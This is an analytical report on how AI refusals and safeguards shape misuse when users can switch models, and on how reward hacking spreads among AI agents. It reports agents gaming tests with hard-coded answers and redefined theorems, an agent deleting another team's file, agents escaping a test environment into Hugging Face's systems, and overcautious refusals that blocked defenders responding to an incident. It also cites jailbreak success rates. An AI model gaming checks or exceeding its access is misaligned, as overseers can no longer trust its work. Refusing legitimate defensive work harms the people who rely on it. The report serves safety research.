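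A temporary gap can also be valuable. Suppose 90% of refused users switch, and the best substitute has a relative usefulness of 0.2 for six months and 0.9 afterwards. The refusals prevent 82% of the harm in the first six months and 19% in the next six, or about half over the year. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best models before attackers have anything similar.

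Preparation time helps only if defenders use it. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. By 22 May 2026, it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, but the maintainers had fixed only 75. Several asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

### Refusals that hit defenders

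For legitimate users, the same formula gives the share of the benefit that a wrong refusal destroys. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with leading closed models, the models' safeguards blocked their requests, so the staff switched to running GLM-5.2 on their own computers.

Even if attackers can easily get around refusals by switching models, a wrong refusal can still harm defenders because they may have less time to switch. An attacker can choose a model weeks in advance, while a company under attack may discover the refusal in the middle of an emergency. Aspen Digital therefore advises organisations to keep ready a capable model that does not depend on another company's safety rules.

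### One severe act and many small ones

The share of harm prevented is a useful measure for fraud or harassment, where thousands of people each do a limited amount of damage. It can mislead when a single success would be catastrophic, as with an attack on a power grid.

Suppose ten groups want help with such an attack, a strict model refuses them all, and each has a 30% chance of getting sufficient help elsewhere. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets it is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The same 30% switching rate left most of the scammers without help, but it leaves this danger almost unchanged. If no other available model is capable enough, however, the refusal prevents all of the additional risk. The risk of a severe act therefore depends mainly on the most permissive system capable of helping, while mass harm depends on the systems people typically use.

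This changes what a new release does to the total:

| New system | Risk of one severe act | Amount of mass misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, and more capable than any lax system | Little change while its safeguards hold | Falls if it attracts people from laxer systems |
| Strict, and no more capable than existing lax systems | Little change | Falls if it attracts people from laxer systems |
| Lax, and more capable than existing lax systems | Rises, even if few people use it | Rises with the number of users |
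| Lax, and less capable than existing lax systems | Little change | Rises if it is cheaper or easier to use |

A new strict system can reduce mass misuse if it draws scammers away from a lax one. Suppose scammers send one million requests a month. A strict system receives 600,000 and answers 5% of them, while a lax one receives 400,000 and answers 80%, so scammers get 350,000 answers. If a new system takes a quarter of the lax system's requests and answers 5% of them, the total falls 21%, to 275,000. This assumes that scammers who are refused do not go back to the lax system. Some would, but OpenAI has found covert campaigns using ChatGPT when more permissive models were available, so a better product can attract people who would get fewer refusals elsewhere.

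Even a less capable AI system with lax safeguards can add to mass misuse if it is cheap and easy to use, as the spread of sexual deepfakes suggests.

The condition "while its safeguards hold" is important for severe harm. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, estimates how often attempts to trick a model into helping with biological weapons succeed. In November 2026, the rate was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success within 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. A successful trick does not necessarily produce an answer that would enable an attack. Still, a persistent person can get past safeguards that rarely fail, so it matters whether the developer notices the failed attempts and closes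 the account.

### What carries over from social platforms

Much of the evidence comes from bans on social media, so applying it to AI requires inference. The most important difference is that people do not need an audience to get help from an AI system. Someone who switches chatbots loses at most some saved conversations and familiar settings, so determined users probably leave more readily than they would leave a social network.

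The capability gap does some of the work that reach does for platforms. Attackers may put up with refusals from a model that is much better than its rivals, just as extremist groups stayed on Telegram for its reach. A simple analogue of expected audience would be:

expected help = capability × chance of an answer

A model with a capability of 100 that answers 40% of an attacker's requests scores 40 on this scale, less than a model with a capability of 60 that answers all of them. The comparison is rough because a refused user can retry within seconds or, as OpenAI has noted, use different models for different steps.

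A small platform may never reach a large audience, but open-weight models have repeatedly matched the capability of older closed models within months. A permissive platform can also shut down, as Voat did, whereas a permissive open-weight release is permanent.

These differences suggest that social media bans displace less of committed users' activity than AI refusals do. It is less clear which displaces more activity among casual users. Most of a banned influencer's casual audience seems to have lost interest, and someone who asks a chatbot for something abusive on impulse may also give up after a refusal. But switching to another chatbot may be easy.

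### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers have written a version of the replaceability argument into their own policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles capabilities that could cause severe harm, including help with biological and chemical weapons. When it published the current version in April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do four things before making a change:

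- confirm that the risk landscape had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level

Fortune reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. The clause has some logic, because the framework covers severe harms, for which the most permissive capable system matters most. If such a system is already available, making other systems strict prevents less harm.

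The weakness is that each company would assess only its own contribution. Suppose 60% of the people a strict developer refuses switch successfully, and the best permissive substitute is half as useful as the strict developer's model. The refusals then prevent 70% of the harm. Now suppose a second developer, whose model is 90% as useful, relaxes its safeguards because a permissive rival exists. The strict developer's refusals then prevent only 46% of the harm, so it has a stronger case for relaxing too. Requiring each developer to stay more protective than the laxest rival would not stop this, because every developer could comply while the general level of protection fell.

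The case for loosening safeguards in response to a rival's release also depends on whether the rival's system is closed or open-weight. The developer of a closed system can fix its safeguards after a bad release, and companies that had loosened theirs in response would have reacted to a problem that no longer existed. An open-weight release is permanent, so the case for loosening is stronger.

OpenAI was still using the Preparedness Framework in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, in a separate document on how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, under the framework, in its forthcoming model Astra. Laws like those in California and the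 EU could limit a downward spiral, because a company's own policy cannot release it from a legal duty when a rival behaves badly.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have had similar provisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Both companies have since revised these documents.

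Governments can also look at one model in isolation. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over a reported way around their safeguards, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic then described testing the same technique on less capable commercial models. Aspen Digital interprets this as an indirect challenge to the value of the restrictions. The comparison is relevant only to tasks the weaker models can do.

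### Sharing information between developers

Developers can also respond to a mixed market by making it harder for banned users to start again elsewhere. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its members have agreed to share information about flaws in their safeguards, people who try to exploit them, and dangerous abilities in their models. OpenAI also publishes reports on the misuse it finds, partly to help other companies recognise it.

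In the formula, sharing lowers *s*. Suppose 80% of banned users find a substitute that is 90% as useful, and half of those use a system whose developer participates in sharing. Without sharing, the ban prevents 28% of the harm. If the participating developers recognise and block every one of these users, *s* falls to 0.4 and the ban prevents 64%. But if the blocked users then download an open-weight model of the same quality, the ban again prevents only 28%.

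Sharing is also harder for AI companies than for platforms that pool hashes, because a user can word a harmful request in many ways and a list of known tricks misses new wording. Account details, like those platforms share through Lantern, would be more useful against people who move between services, but a mistaken report could lock a legitimate security researcher out of several systems at once.

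### AI agents that cheat

Differences between models can also matter when users don't switch between them. An AI *agent* carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, and companies increasingly combine several agents in one project. If the agents run on models from different developers, a permissive model's behaviour may directly influence a stricter model's behaviour.

Most of the research on this concerns *reward hacking*, where an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Gray Swan measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaging over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

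A model's developer only partly predicts how often the model cheats. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that several open-weight models were among the worst, but that two closed models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 (50.9%), had even higher rates.

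The tracker scores each model separately, so it doesn't measure how models influence each other. Its scores do suggest how cheating could start in a mixed team. If ten agents each cheat independently in 0.8% of runs, the chance that at least one cheats is about 8%. Replacing one of them with an agent that cheats in 62.8% of runs raises the chance to 65%.

### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens after a first cheat. Agents received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Their instructions forbade tricks and told them to report a task they could not complete. An honest agent failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

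In one set of experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others were always honest. The share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with the shared record, because most agents did not get their cheating neighbours at random. But the rise from round to round also suggests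 copying.

The effect did not last in the networks, where none of the agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Warnings posted by the honest agents also helped, keeping cheating at 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. Afterwards, 82% of agents still cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

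All the agents in the networks used the same OpenAI model, so the 44% figure does not show what happens when a company mixes models. Vaid's smaller tests suggest that the mixture would matter. Every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Including some agents that behave like Opus 5.5 might slow the spread of cheating through a network, though Vaid did not test this.

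### Tests that mix models

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, directly tested how one model influences another. They trained small open-weight models in a way that led the models to trick the software that checks code. They then showed the resulting programs to agents based on 14 other models and measured how often those agents used the same tricks.

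The table gives results for agents that saw ten programs from a model based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. The last column covers only tasks where the agent's first attempt failed and the agent could retry with an error report.

| Model that saw the programs | Cheated on first attempt | Cheated after a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 8.7% |
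| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 1.3% |

A weak, freely available model can make a much stronger closed model cheat. The results after a failed attempt varied considerably between repetitions, but they show that a model that seems resistant at first may start cheating when honest work keeps failing. A low cheating rate does not always indicate good safeguards, because some models may be unable to cheat this way.

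Hu and colleagues found high rates for one Claude model and low rates for GPT-5.5, while Vaid found the opposite pattern with other models from the same two companies. The studies used different tasks and tricks. A company that combines models would have to test its particular combination, because a model's developer is a poor predictor of its rate.

Hu and colleagues also derived a condition for a cheat to spread along a chain of agents. When cheats are rare, each step multiplies their share of the accepted work by about

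*R* = *k* × *θ* / *u*

where *k* is the number of earlier solutions each agent sees, *θ* is the chance that it adopts the cheat when one of them contains it, and *u* is its chance of passing when none does. With five solutions, a 10% chance of adoption and an 80% chance of passing, *R* is about 0.6 and the cheat dies out. On a harder task, with a 30% chance of passing, *R* is about 1.7 and the cheat spreads. Honest solutions crowd out cheats when the task is easy enough to produce plenty of them.

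Cheating can also win an agent more work. Hu and colleagues let a coordinating model assign tasks to four agents based partly on how often each had passed the checks. Several coordinators chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of the same model. When another model combined the agents' solutions into one, the result almost never included a cheat if an honest agent had also passed. Separate reviewing models also blocked most cheats, but they rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the checks.

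Ideas can spread between agents in a similar way. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six a belief and an instruction to spread it. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all spread. Beliefs also spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other agent, which suggests that placing a resistant model in that position could protect the rest of a mixed team.

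Similar behaviour also seems to occur without a planted cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The system automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones and copied the method.

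The amount of influence is harder to judge outside controlled experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up exploits from a message board. The agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged behaviour that had started without it. Separating influence from selection is also difficult in studies of people who join fringe platforms.
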